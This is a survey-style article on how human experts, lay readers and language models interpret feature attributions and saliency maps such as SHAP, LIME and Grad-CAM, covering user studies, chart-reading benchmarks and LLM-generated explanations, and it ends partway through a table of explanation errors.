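# How human experts and language models read feature attributions and saliency maps

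## Feature attributions, saliency maps and their readers

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts can be columns in a table, words in a text or pixels in an image. A saliency map shows the scores as a heatmap over the image or as highlighting over the text. Developers and auditors want these scores because the most accurate models tend to be neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees, whose workings nobody can follow directly. The task model is the model whose predictions need explaining, and the reader is whoever interprets the explanation.

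For most of the field's history, only people read feature attributions. Language models now read them too, and people use these models to turn scores into prose, grade explanations and replace human participants in studies. Testing whether the models read attributions as well as the people they replace first requires knowing what attributions show and what a correct reading would be.

### Where the scores come from

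Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, now the most widely used attribution method for tabular data. It rests on a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. With features as the team members and the model's output as the winnings, the score of feature *i* is

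$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The bracketed term is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change in output when *i* is added, taken over every possible ordering.

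Suppose a credit model predicts the probability that an applicant defaults from two features, loan length and account balance. For one applicant, the output is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with loan length alone, 0.3 with account balance alone and 0.9 with both. Adding loan length first raises the output by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and adding it second raises the output by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so its score is the average, 0.45. Account balance raises the output by 0.1 when added first and 0.4 when added second, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.7, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

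Alone, the two features add 0.3 and 0.1. Another 0.3 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. The final scores don't show this split, so a reader can't tell how much of each score depends on having both features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only this rule satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The proof does not define "missing" for a model that needs every column filled in. SHAP uses the model's expected output given the features that are present, which in practice means averaging over other cases in a dataset. The starting value of 0.2 is an average of this kind, so a different set of background cases can give the same applicant different scores. The scores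 are also hard to compute exactly because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so most versions of SHAP estimate the sum or use the structure of a particular type of model.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year earlier. LIME needs only the task model's outputs. It makes thousands of altered copies of one input, deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and runs the task model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. They describe the task model only near this one input, so a word that matters a lot in one review may not matter in the next. If the task model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will describe it well. Scores for patches also can't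 explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no patch is responsible.

Grad-CAM, by contrast, uses values from inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters, each producing a map of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last of these layers and computes the gradient of the class score for each one, which measures how much the score would change if the values in the map rose slightly. It averages each map's gradients into a single weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. In the networks described in the paper, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph. The smooth heatmap that a viewer sees is therefore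 an enlargement of 196 numbers, and it leaves out any net evidence against the class. Newer image models called vision transformers cut the picture into tokens, and for these models even the location of the highlighted areas needs careful interpretation. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, a map supports a claim about location only if the choice of layer, the handling of tokens and the reshaping into a grid allow it. Several methods called Grad-CAM compute something else.

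### From scores to pictures

The simplest display is a bar chart. For the credit applicant it has two bars, 0.45 for loan length and 0.25 for account balance. The bar for a feature that lowered the output would point the other way. A waterfall plot also shows the starting point, the model's average output (here 0.2), at the bottom. The bar for account balance runs from 0.2 to 0.45, and the bar for loan length from 0.45 to the final 0.9. Bars are red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. The documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot* notes that for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble library, the axis shows log-odds by default. On that scale zero corresponds to a probability of one half, and two bars of equal length can represent quite different changes in probability.

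Both of these displays explain one prediction, while SHAP's *beeswarm plot* covers a whole dataset. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row, placed left or right by its SHAP score and coloured by the feature's value. In a plot of an income model, a cluster of blue dots on the left of the age row means that low ages pushed the prediction down. The plot sorts features by their average absolute score, so a feature that has a large effect on only a few cases can sit near the bottom or drop out of the ten rows shown by default. A bar chart of the same averages also omits the individual cases and the direction of each effect.

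For images and text, the scores are usually displayed on the input itself. Grad-CAM's grid becomes a coloured overlay on the image. LIME often shows only the influential patches of an image and greys out the rest. For a text classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, Ribeiro and colleagues put a bar chart of words beside the highlighted post, with green for words that favoured one class and magenta for words that favoured the other. Colour stands for a feature's value in a beeswarm plot, the direction of influence in a waterfall plot and a class in LIME's text display. A reader who has learned one of these conventions can easily apply it to the wrong chart.

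### Three steps of reading

Reading an attribution takes three steps. The reader decodes the display (such as which bar is longest and which way it points), infers what the task model relied on, and acts on that inference, perhaps by rejecting a prediction or retraining the model. Education research describes similar levels for reading ordinary graphs. *PREVis* (2024), a paper on measuring chart readability, recounts Curcio's distinction between reading the data, reading between the data and reading beyond the data. Reading beyond the data in an attribution means making a claim about the task model, which the reader usually cannot check from the chart alone.

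An example in SHAP's documentation shows how a reader can decode a plot correctly and then draw an unsupported inference from it. The model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. One person's waterfall plot has a long blue bar beside a capital gain of $2,174, and a reader can easily see that the gain lowered the prediction a great deal. The plot covers only that person, so it cannot show how the output changes with the size of the gain. A reader may still naturally infer that capital gains lower the model's predictions in general, and that a larger gain would lower this one further. A scatter plot over many people shows an odder pattern, in which small gains predict a low income more strongly than no gain at all.

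The credit example can mislead readers in a similar way. Someone who correctly reads 0.45 for loan length may conclude that the default probability would fall by 0.45 without that feature, but it would fall by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The conclusion would be right for a second model, which outputs 0.65 for loan length alone and 0.45 for account balance alone. Both models produce the same chart, so even a skilled reader cannot tell from it which model is being explained.

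Readers can also draw the right inference from an explanation and still act wrongly on it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Since 25 and 3 add up to more than 27, at least one student named snow and still trusted the classifier. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the same pictures twice, since no comparison group saw them again without explanations.

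### Faithfulness and plausibility

If the scores are wrong, a reader can decode them perfectly, reason carefully and still end up with a false belief about the task model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader. Researchers had often conflated the two. A radiologist would find a heatmap centred on a tumour plausible whether or not the network used the tumour.

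Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also do not accept users' improved performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the task model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model relied on. The same caution applies to simulatability, a measure of how well readers predict the task model's outputs after seeing explanations.

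Their argument has less force where researchers have planted the cue themselves, as with the snow, because they then know what the model learned to use. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used planted cues to separate the two properties. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts that gave away the answer, such as a coloured square in the corner. They trained some models with an extra goal that pushed the attribution onto the garment, which raised the share landing there by up to 14 percentage points on average. If a model has stopped using the shortcut, its accuracy should improve on images where the shortcut no longer matches the answer, but that accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background masked out raised it more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The images are artificial, but the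 result casts doubt on checking a model by whether its heatmap falls in a sensible place.

Tests of faithfulness therefore change the input and measure the effect on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes two common ones. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the top-scoring features, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. If loan length is the top feature for the credit applicant, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.4. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which different criteria rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Looking at the map cannot settle which explanation is more faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness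 Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain.

### Who reads

Human readers differ in what they already know. A domain expert knows the subject of the task but perhaps little about machine learning. In a study of 70 healthcare professionals, which *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) later adapted for language models, one group used SHAP-based importance scores and decision rules to try to improve a classifier by editing its training data. Such professionals can tell when a cue makes no medical sense, but may never have seen a log-odds axis. Experts consulted for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, variously called SHAP plots "somewhat useful", "uninformative"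 and "too difficult for me".

An explanation expert has the opposite profile. The graduate students who looked at the huskies knew what a spurious correlation was and needed no special knowledge of dogs, but they would have been less well equipped for a chest X-ray. Lay people may have neither kind of training, though they often have the most at stake. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, note that the EU's AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. A rejected applicant can do little with a SHAP value of +0.135. Even ordinary charts demand more of viewers than designers tend to assume. *What Cognitive Accessibility Reveals About Data Visualization* (2026) lists literacy, numeracy and practice with graphs among the requirements, and notes that low literacy and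 numeracy are common.

A model reader is a language model that interprets an explanation of another model. Text-only models receive the explanation as text, not as a chart. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rows of four items: a feature, its value, its contribution and the feature's average value. One row for a house-price model listed the second floor's area as 854 square feet, its contribution as 12,757.83 and the average area as 583 square feet. A model given such a row does not have to interpret colours or measure bars, so its task differs from that of a person looking at a plot of the same scores.

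Multimodal models accept images, so in principle they could be shown the same heatmap as a radiologist, but studies don't always do this. Kenny and colleagues gave their multimodal models a screenshot of the data distribution but wrote the feature attributions out as numbers. A good result under those conditions is evidence about how well the models read numbers, and leaves open how well they would read a waterfall plot.

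### What language models now do with explanations

The oldest of the three jobs is translation, in which a language model turns the scores into a short written account for someone who cannot use the chart. In a pilot study with 20 participants, Zytek and colleagues found that 12 preferred the written version and 4 the bar chart. But such preferences reflect how plausible the text seems, and a fluent paragraph can misreport the scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that particular feature values prompted language models to make plausible but false statements about applicants. An applicant who never sees the scores has no way to notice these errors. Checking a translation requires the original scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP input.

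The second job is that of an LLM judge, a language model that rates explanations or interpretations. *XAI-Arena* (2026) uses LLM judges to rate the output of explanation methods. If a judge misreads a chart, its rating will be based on that misreading. Even if it reads the chart perfectly, Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies. Without access to the task model, the judge can't assess faithfulness any better than a person can, so its rating also measures plausibility.

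In the third job, the language model is a surrogate participant, answering in place of a human subject. The surrogate has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct readings, so a model that never confuses log-odds with probabilities would be a poor stand-in for nurses who do. It can also make mistakes that people don't. When Kenny and colleagues examined their models' attempts at the classifier-improvement task, they found that the models had difficulty interpreting the supplied information.

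An experiment can use the same language models to write explanations and to read them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn SHAP scores for an energy forecast into prose, then had both models play the non-expert who uses that prose. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, the prose never improved accuracy. Each model read prose written by both, which guards against a model favouring its own text but not against a misreading that both share. Because no people took part, the experiment cannot show whether human readers would have fared differently.

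## What human experts and lay readers get right and wrong

People can usually tell which part of a feature attribution has the highest score. But in controlled studies, irrelevant details of the display change how people interpret it, and many overestimate how much they have learned about the task model. Heatmaps have still helped factory workers and radiologists make better decisions. These results are easier to reconcile if we separate questions about the input, such as whether a circuit board has a defect, from questions about the task model.

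### Highlighted words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether lay readers interpret highlighting correctly. They recruited 50 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each one 150 short review sentences with the words shaded in red. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. The shades were in fact random, so any match with a participant's own sense of which words mattered was due to chance.

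Colour had by far the largest effect on participants' 7,500 ratings. At the same shade, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose slowly during the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly reporting which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. But a task model may well rely on punctuation, and discovering such things is a main reason to look at an attribution.

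Word length, sentence length and time again had effects when 25 German speakers rated sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. Word position and capital letters also had an effect, though neither had in English. A further English study with 60 participants used scores from a real attribution method and again found an effect of word length, but not of position. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a length bias than for a position bias.

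The same 60 people also tried other displays. Bar charts removed the length effect, because long and short words get the same space for their bars. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted biases stopped the upward drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other biases remained after both changes.

The shading of adjacent words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowd workers to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, some shaded at random and others by SHAP score. The length bias appeared in both cases. With random shades, a strongly shaded first word in a phrase such as "New York" raised the perceived importance of a moderately shaded second word, while a strongly shaded neighbour from outside the phrase lowered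 it. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right. These differences would make it hard for a designer to correct for the effect with a fixed rule. Neither team could calculate an error rate, because no rating from 1 to 7 is correct for a given shade, but both showed that two words with the same score can seem differently important to a reader.

### Heatmaps over images

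The way software draws a saliency map affects whether the map seems to fit an object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) had 90 lay participants judge Grad-CAM maps of everyday photographs. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw a plain mask marking every pixel above a cut-off. Each screen showed one map in nine versions with different settings, and participants selected every version that captured the outlined object. The researchers chose maps that only partly fitted the object, because the display should matter little in clear cases.

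When a map covered more than the object, participants accepted an average of 4.24 of the nine versions when they were shown as contours, 3.90 as heatmaps and 2.63 as masks. They seem to have used the fainter colours to discount the less important regions, which they could not do with a mask. For heatmaps, the most influential setting was the value below which everything gets the darkest colour. An analyst can change what readers conclude by changing that value, without changing the scores.

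Participants also accepted more versions of a map that covered too much than versions that covered too little, 3.59 on average against 2.41. This leniency could mislead an audit. If a map of a husky spills onto the snow, a lenient reader may decide that the model looked at the dog and overlook the spill, which is the evidence that matters. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the map fitted the object, so their results concern plausibility.

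Knowledge of the subject affects what a reader expects a map to highlight. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) studied saliency maps for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The 33 participants, recruited at two German universities, marked the region of a painting that matched a word, then ranked seven maps by how well they reflected that region. Participants agreed strongly on the rankings for concrete targets. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake. Agreement was low for "lustful", and no method ranked ahead of the others.

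Schneider found no statistically significant effect of art-historical expertise on the rankings, but the study could easily have missed one. 62.5% of participants reported only basic knowledge, which left about a dozen people above that level. Some of the markings also suggest that expertise would matter. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary, and someone who makes that mistake will prefer a saliency map that highlights the wrong women too.

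### Beliefs about the task model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Their participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading in the cells showed the SHAP scores. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 crowd workers online. Most had little practical knowledge of AI.

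Participants then answered eight questions about what the model would predict for particular applicants. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the table. In the moderated group, 48% had already lowered their rating after writing out how they thought the model worked, compared with 25% of the crowd workers, who spent much less time on the tasks.

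Both groups beat chance, but this doesn't show that the SHAP scores helped, because the predictions alone may have taught people something. The study lacked a no-explanation baseline, in which similar readers do the same task after seeing the predictions without the scores.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where they went wrong. Some assumed that a feature's effect always grows or shrinks steadily with its value. Others built general rules from striking cases, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed the role of another feature. This mistake is easy to make with SHAP because its scores don't show joint effects, as in the credit example.

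More explanation does not necessarily solve the problem. In a small trial reported in *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik gave 16 graduates 10 to 15 minutes to explore an interface with summary charts and written notes. They then predicted the model's output for six applicants with the summary charts still available, and six of the 16 did worse than random guessing. A participant with extensive machine-learning experience had an average error of 0.33, compared with 1.8 for guessing, but a participant with no such experience had an error of 0.8. The trial was too small to separate the effect of training from differences between individuals.

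Professionals trained in machine learning don't always read explanations carefully either. Chromik and colleagues recount a 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, in which Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists and machine-learning engineers using interpretability tools. The participants took the plots at face value and often failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. Many also misunderstood what SHAP's plots show. A data scientist may therefore not be an explanation expert in the full sense, which requires knowing how the particular method works.

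People can trust numbers for reasons unrelated to what the numbers mean. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants saw explanations of an artificial agent's behaviour, some in words and some as bare numbers. The numbers were unlabelled Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each available action. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, reports that people with AI training associated the numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, while people without it took their obscurity as a sign of intelligence. Q-values are not feature attributions, so whether SHAP scores have the same effect remains to be tested. If they do, recruiting only AI specialists for a study would not avoid the bias.

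Fluent prose carries a similar risk. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with an AI's help. Some predictions came with a Grad-CAM map alone, and others with a map and a commentary by GPT-4o. With the commentary, participants became more confident but no more accurate, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions.

### Where heatmaps helped experts

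The strongest evidence that experts benefit comes from two randomised experiments. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. One group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

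Workers who saw only the score reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and those with the heatmap reached 96.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved, so nobody can do well by approving everything. The heatmap group caught 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% in the other group, and worked just as fast. They followed more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6% compared with 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% compared with 86.4%).

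In the medical experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with a heatmap added. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The reported figures imply that radiologists correctly identified about 68% of the lesion-free X-rays with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap added.

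Radiologists who had the heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions than those without them (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%), as one would expect if the heatmaps simply made people more willing to agree with the AI. Because the AI was right about most of the X-rays, agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy on its own. That can't explain the factory result, where workers followed more of the correct predictions and also overruled more of the wrong ones.

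In both experiments, the figures for overruled mistakes are based on only a few AI mistakes. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. A different set of mistakes could have given different results, however many people judged them. Everyone also saw the AI's score, so the experiments show what a heatmap adds to a score but not how the experts would have done alone.

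### Why some readers gained and others did not

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. A factory worker who sees a red patch on a heatmap of a circuit board can compare that spot with the faultless board and decide whether there is a defect. The heatmap saves searching, and the worker needs no theory of how the task model works. Chromik and colleagues' lenders had to predict the task model's behaviour, and they couldn't check their theory of it by looking at an applicant's details. Good performance on the factory task is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the task model.

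Expertise seems to explain less of the factory result than one might expect. Senoner and colleagues repeated the inspection task with non-experts from Mechanical Turk, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points with heatmaps, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The gains in detecting defects were almost identical, at 11.3 and 11.0 points. Checking a marked spot for a missing component seems to take little training, but deciding whether a marked shadow on an X-ray is a lesion takes much more. A lay group might therefore gain nothing from heatmaps on X-rays, or might accept whatever the AI marked. The medical experiment had no lay group to test this.

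The maps also differed. The factory heatmaps marked deviations from a faultless product, so the highlighted area was the suspected fault. In the X-rays, the colours marked the regions most relevant to the AI's prediction, which may not match a lesion. Senoner and colleagues did not vary how faithful the maps were, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit would remain with unfaithful ones. They mention an earlier clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Its participants also saw explanations from deliberately biased models, and Senoner and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced their trust in the AI. If so, the benefit of a good map depends partly on the other maps a reader has seen.

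### What a comparison should record

Studies that compare people with language models should measure subject knowledge and knowledge of the explanation method separately. None of the experiments above varied both, so they can't show which matters more for a given task. Short tests would be more informative than job titles or self-description. For example, a radiologist could look for lesions in a few X-rays without any AI, and every reader could explain what zero means on a waterfall plot's log-odds axis. The language model should take the same tests. If it passes both, comparing it with a person who also passes both would be fairer than comparing it with a radiologist who fails the second.

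The record should also include the exact display and the order of the items. A person who sees highlighted words is exposed to the word-length bias, but a language model that receives the scores as numbers gets no coloured patches. People's ratings also gradually rise over 150 sentences, whereas earlier sentences can't influence a model that gets each one in a separate prompt. Unless researchers account for these differences, they may mistake an effect of the procedure for a difference in reading skill.

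Finally, the items need to include plenty of wrong predictions by the task model. If the model is accurate and the cases are sampled at random, a reader who always agrees with it will look skilled because few items contain mistakes. Researchers can include more of the model's mistakes and report separately how often each reader accepts correct predictions and rejects wrong ones.

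## What language models get right and wrong

The best language models now answer questions about ordinary charts more accurately than the general public does. They are less reliable when the answer depends on exact position or colour, and some answer from prior knowledge when a chart contradicts it. Their written explanations of feature attributions can sound right even if the attributions had little influence on the text.

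### Reading values from charts

Most studies of chart reading use the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 common kinds of chart. It was designed for people, who averaged 65.5%. The original charts may have been in language models' training data, so Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, redrew them with random values that changed the right answers. GPT-4 beat the public on only 14 of the 53 questions, and an early version of Gemini on only 15. In pilot tests, the models relied on a chart's printed labels even when the data didn't match them.

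Those results are now out of date. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, repeated the test with new charts and asked each question 120 times, changing the order of the options. GPT-5.2 Pro got 91.1% right and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%, and each beat the public on 47 questions. Both did very well on stacked bar charts, which people find hard. Only 38% of the public correctly read the size of one segment, while the two models did so in at least 95% of attempts.

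The remaining failures matter more for attributions:

| Question | General public | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a scatterplot | 85% | 33% | 7% |
| Find the extreme value in a stacked area chart | 97% | 0% | 35% |
| Make a comparison on a colour-coded map | 92% | 1% | 100% |
| Read a value from a colour-coded map | 24% | 100% | 40% |

A beeswarm plot is a kind of scatterplot, and a heatmap shows values in colour much as a colour-coded map does. But each percentage for the models comes from 120 attempts at a single question. The table therefore shows particular failures and provides little evidence of how often the models fail on such charts in general.

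Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 79.9%, partly because of the marking. The model tended to discuss every option before reaching a conclusion, and the researchers' script could mark such an answer wrong even when the conclusion was right. In *RAMP* (2026), changing only the answer format also changed other models' accuracy on chart questions and other visual tasks. Many answers switched between right and wrong, and these switches could cancel out in the total. Anyone comparing models with people should therefore check a sample of the marked answers by hand.

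The comparison with the public is also inexact, because people saw the original charts and could skip questions, while the models saw redrawn charts and had to guess when unsure.

Newer models have come close to perfect scores. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 99.7% on the original VLAT and 93.3% on a version with random data. Models still do worse on images packed with information. On *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual test of such images, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% in English and 77.3% in Telugu.

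### Position and colour

A heatmap usually lacks the axis labels and printed numbers that help a reader check a chart, so the reader must judge the position and strength of its colours. Tests of basic vision suggest that language models are weakest at this kind of judgement.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This may be because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never picked up.

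When a multimodal model reads a heatmap of one of the husky photographs, the finding depends on whether the red patch covers the dog or the snow beside it. If the model misjudges where the patch is, its account of the classifier will be wrong however well it reasons. It may also locate the patch correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next, so researchers should show it each map several times and report how often its answers agree.

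Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their test exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use. It also wasn't designed to test saliency maps. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy. But according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

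### Where a model looks

Multimodal models cut an image into patches, and attention weights determine how much they draw on each patch as they produce each word of an answer. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) combine these weights across the whole language model and overlay the result on the image, with a separate map for each word. When a model misreads a chart, for example by naming the wrong bar as the longest, a researcher can see whether its attention fell on that bar, on a label or somewhere else.

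Hutchinson and colleagues checked the maps by deleting highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the output. The results support the maps' faithfulness. But even a faithful map can't show how the model interpreted the region. For example, a model may attend to the right dot in a scatterplot and still misjudge its height.

*Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025), a study of 235 people, found that those who scored well on chart-reading tests generally focused their attention, while low scorers explored more. The researchers could predict a person's chart-reading ability from a single attention map with 86% accuracy. A tightly focused map from a language model, however, doesn't show that the model reads like an expert, because attention weights are a different quantity from human attention and the map's appearance depends on how researchers combine the weights.

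Researchers have a lot of freedom in how they combine maps from different layers. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) added the maps because this brought out more interesting patterns than multiplying them. That is a judgement about how the maps look, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* recommends that anyone using Grad-CAM to claim that a model has linked words to part of an image state which words the map refers to and how they combined the scores.

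### Turning scores into prose

Language models usually interpret attributions in prose. When the scores come from a saliency map, this is called saliency map verbalization.

*LangXAI*, a 2024 demonstration by Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, was an early system for images. It gave GPT-4 Vision a photograph, a saliency map, the task model's prediction and the correct answer, and GPT-4 Vision wrote an explanation for people who knew little about computer vision. To test the system, one expert described five examples for each of three tasks. The researchers compared the expert's descriptions with the model's explanations using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that gives 1 for a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign of deep comprehension.

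The scores don't justify that conclusion, because two descriptions of the same photograph will have a lot in common even if one of them gets the saliency map wrong. Shuffled explanations, here maps taken from other photographs, would have shown how much of the similarity had nothing to do with the map. GPT-4 Vision was also given the correct answer, so it could write a sensible account of a mistake, such as a husky classified as a wolf, without using the map. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a larger pipeline in which vision-language models read Grad-CAM maps and also score the task model's predictions, so misread maps could affect the evaluation as well as the explanation.

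A later experiment with numerical data did include explanations written without attributions. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, varying the forecasting model, the attribution method, the prompt and the language model that wrote the text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

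Explanations based on SHAP and on LIME both averaged 4.28, and those written without attributions averaged 4.24. These averages exclude one forecasting model that had no SHAP or LIME scores. Attributions made a statistically significant difference only to ratings of how useful the text would be to experts, where they explained about 2% of the variation. The choice of language model mattered far more than any other factor. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-4o and Llama 3, but it was also one of the two judges, so some of its lead may come from rating its own writing more highly.

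The accuracy ratings are especially hard to interpret, and a high one is weak evidence that an explanation reports its attributions correctly. Lukassen and colleagues defined accuracy as faithfulness to the attributions, with the right signs and roughly the right sizes. Yet explanations written without attributions averaged 4.49 for accuracy, compared with 4.53 for those written with SHAP and 4.57 for those written with LIME. The explanations without attributions had nothing to be faithful to, so the judges must have been rewarding something else.

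The attributions may have made so little difference because household electricity use follows intuitive patterns, such as higher use in winter, which is partly why Lukassen and colleagues chose it. A language model given the forecast, the week of the year and the previous weeks' consumption can write a convincing explanation from general knowledge. This would be harder if the task model relied on a cue that nobody would expect, such as the snow behind the wolves.

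### Four kinds of error

A single quality score doesn't show what went wrong in an explanation. The credit applicant from earlier, with SHAP scores of 0.45 for loan length and 0.25 for account balance, can illustrate four kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misread value or sign | "The account balance lowered the predicted risk." | The score is positive, so the balance raised it. |
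| Invented cause | "Loan length raised the risk because the applicant often changes jobs." | Nothing in the data mentions jobs. |
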